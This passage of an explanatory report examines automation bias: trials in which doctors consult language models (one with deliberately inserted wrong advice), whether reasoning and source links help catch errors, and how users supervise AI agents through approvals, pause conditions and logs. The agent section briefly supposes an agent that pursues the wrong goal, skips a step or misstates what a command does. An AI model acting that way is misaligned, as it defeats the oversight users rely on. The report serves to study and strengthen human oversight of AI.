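Because the assistant worked only from the user's notes, it could not add facts the user had left out. A neat summary may also make incomplete notes look complete. Greengrass describes a similar risk in hospitals, where an AI summary for the next shift could keep a diagnosis but omit the doubts about it and the alternatives.

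### Doctors who consult a language model

Early results in medicine showed that access to a strong model doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases, and their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

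So access to the model gained these doctors about 2 of the 16 points available. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gained more than half of the points available, whether they consulted the AI first or second. The trials differed in too many ways for a precise comparison, but one difference is that doctors in the later trial had to give the AI every case. A user who merely has access to a chat assistant must think to ask for its advice, and then ask well.

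*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that, unlike the previous two, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. It took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

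| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors who received wrong advice gave the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the affected cases, a drop of 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model. If the wrong advice had no effect on doctors who didn't consult the model, the drop among those who did would be about 41 points.

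The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but it compares doctors given wrong advice with doctors given right advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the difference may be the help that the group given wrong advice did not get. If, hypothetically, these doctors would have been right in 75% of cases on their own, right advice would have raised their accuracy by about 16 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 13. Only the 13 points would be errors caused by the advice.

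In the trial, 20 hours of training didn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm, because every doctor had received it. The errors were in prepared recommendations, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors respond to text from a language model than of whether they could have exposed the errors by asking further questions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a possible remedy. Doctors using ChatGPT-5.1 learn how accurate the model is in general, then see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Like any confidence display, the signal can help only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

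Most of these trials gave doctors a complete written case, so the assistant could not influence which facts they collected, as it can in a real consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of overreliance on a voice-based system that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. A suggestion at that stage might prompt a question the doctor had forgotten, but it might also lead the doctor to ask only about the suggested disease. To measure these effects, researchers would need to score the questions doctors ask as well as their final diagnosis.

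### Showing the model's reasoning and sources

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary language, so they might seem well suited to helping users catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that such explanations can help doctors understand and verify a suggested diagnosis. It also notes that earlier studies mostly scored the diagnoses and neglected how the explanations affected doctors' decisions.

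In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, written reasoning made people follow both right and wrong labels more often. Those explanations were short, so a longer account of the model's steps might have a different effect.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested how doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases were affected by a model's response and its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before answering. The doctors revised their answers after seeing the response, and again after seeing the chain of thought. When the response was biased, their answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and adding the chain of thought did not reduce this effect.

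This is weak evidence about whether the reasoning exposed errors. A doctor who keeps the same answer after bad advice may have been right to keep it, so an unchanged answer shouldn't count as a failure in the same way as one that gets worse. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. The odds ratio for the effect of a biased response after doctors saw the chain of thought was 54, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 6,921. Doctors did rate biased responses lower than others, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But a doctor can notice that advice is poor and still not know the right diagnosis, especially for a rare disease.

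Links to sources lead to evidence that the model did not write. The best support for them comes from experiments like those Fok and Weld collected, in which people could check an answer against a relevant passage. It is reasonable to expect the same benefit from a chat assistant's links if they open at the exact sentence that supports the claim.

Long answers are harder to check. Suppose an assistant makes 12 claims with a link for each, and one claim is false. If checking a link takes 30 seconds, checking all of them takes six minutes. A user who opens two at random has a one-in-six chance of opening the link for the false claim. The user may come away reassured, and the 12 links may themselves look like proof of careful work. Links also can't show evidence that the assistant left out, such as a trial that found the opposite.

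A designer could reduce the work by marking the few claims the recommendation depends on. For a doctor choosing a drug dose, those might be the patient's kidney function and the limit in the prescribing guidelines. The assistant would have to identify those claims correctly, so the marking would also need to be tested with some wrong answers included.

### Which earlier findings have been tested with language models?

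The findings from cockpits, X-rays and simple classifiers don't all have the same standing here.

| Finding from other aids | Evidence with language models | What still rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice makes people less accurate | Doctors did worse with inserted errors than with unaltered advice | How much worse they did than they would have done alone |
| The order of advice and first answer matters | Doctors' own answers influenced the AI's analysis; overall scores did not differ clearly | Whether answering first protects people from a wrong chat answer |
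| Reasons can make advice more persuasive | Written reasoning made tutors and volunteers follow more right and wrong labels | Whether people react in the same way to long step-by-step reasoning |
| People do better when they can check the evidence cheaply | Managers were more willing to rely on chat after verifying it, by their own account | Whether links in chat answers help people catch errors |
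| Wrong commands do more harm than wrong status information | None of the experiments above compared the two | Whether an assistant should describe the situation and leave out the recommendation |
| A deadline makes people follow more poor advice when they see it first | The doctors' trials had time limits but did not vary them | Whether hurried users ask fewer questions or accept more errors |

### Supervising an agent

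An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, booking travel or sending messages. When it acts without waiting for the user, it is more than a decision aid, and the user becomes a supervisor. A supervisor can usually review the agent's plan, approve individual steps and stop the run. The experiments on pilots, drivers and students apply to all three only by analogy, because none involved an agent that writes its own plan and acts on it.

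Greengrass uses three properties, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, to judge how safely people can use an AI's output. People should be able to detect an error, they should be able to correct it without disproportionate effort, and an error should not be able to cause serious consequences by itself. The last property takes almost no extra work to achieve with advice, because nothing happens until the user acts, but someone has to build it into an agent by limiting what the agent can do or requiring approval before it acts.

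A misunderstanding is easiest to fix while the user is reviewing the agent's plan. If a manager asks an agent to cancel duplicate orders and the plan defines a duplicate as any two orders from the same customer, the manager can correct the definition before any orders are cancelled. But a complete plan can also anchor the user's judgment, as the computer's finished routes did for the pilots. Before reading the plan, the user can write down what the agent must not change, and then check the plan against that list.

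A plan also can't show what the agent will find when it starts work. For example, a user might approve a plan to update every customer's address from a spreadsheet, and the agent might then find that half of the rows are out of date. The user therefore needs another chance to intervene when the plan's assumptions turn out to be wrong.

Approving every step seems safer, but most steps are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. For 45 of them, an error would cost 10, and for the other five, which can't be undone, it would cost 1,000. A check exposes 60% of errors and costs 1. By the earlier formula, checking is worth:

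- 0.01 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.06 for each ordinary step
- 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6 for each irreversible step

Checking all 50 steps costs 50, which is more than the 32.7 in losses it prevents on average. Checking only the five irreversible steps costs 5 and prevents losses of 30. This assumes that the system can tell which steps are irreversible and that a user who sees 50 requests checks the last as carefully as the first. The second assumption is doubtful, because a request at every step, like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, doesn't help users decide where to look.

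When an agent asks for approval, the request should show what will change. A user who can't read a command will find it hard to judge "Allow the agent to run this command?" but can make a decision about "Delete 214 files, 12 of which have no backup." The agent may be wrong about what the command does, so separate software should count the files and check for backups.

Asking for approval at the right steps doesn't protect against an agent that does every step properly but pursues the wrong goal, or one that skips a necessary step. A user who doesn't notice the skipped step makes an omission error, a kind of error that neither a second crew member nor training reduced in Skitka's experiment. Users can easily make this error when they watch an agent's progress messages, because a skipped step produces no message.

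Stopping an agent's run depends on the user monitoring it. The authority to intervene doesn't keep users attentive, just as it doesn't keep drivers attentive when they use Autopilot. Users also have a good reason to do something else while an agent works for an hour, since they use it to save that hour. It is more realistic to have the run pause under conditions the user set beforehand, such as spending more than a fixed amount or contacting someone outside the company.

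Developers can record how often users approve steps and interrupt runs, but these counts, like any acceptance rate, don't show whether the user was right to approve or interrupt. A user who stops approving steps individually may have given up checking or may have switched to checking the finished work. To judge how well users oversee an agent, a developer would need to know which steps were wrong, what the user looked at before approving them, and whether each interruption prevented an error or stopped a good run.

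Even a well-timed interruption can leave a task half done. A user who stops an agent after it has moved 300 of 500 records has to find out which ones it moved before finishing the job or reversing it. A user who has delegated a task for months may also be out of practice, like the students in the life-support experiment whose aid had carried out the actions. A log of completed actions and a button that restores the previous state would make it easier to take over and make people less reluctant to stop a run when they are unsure.
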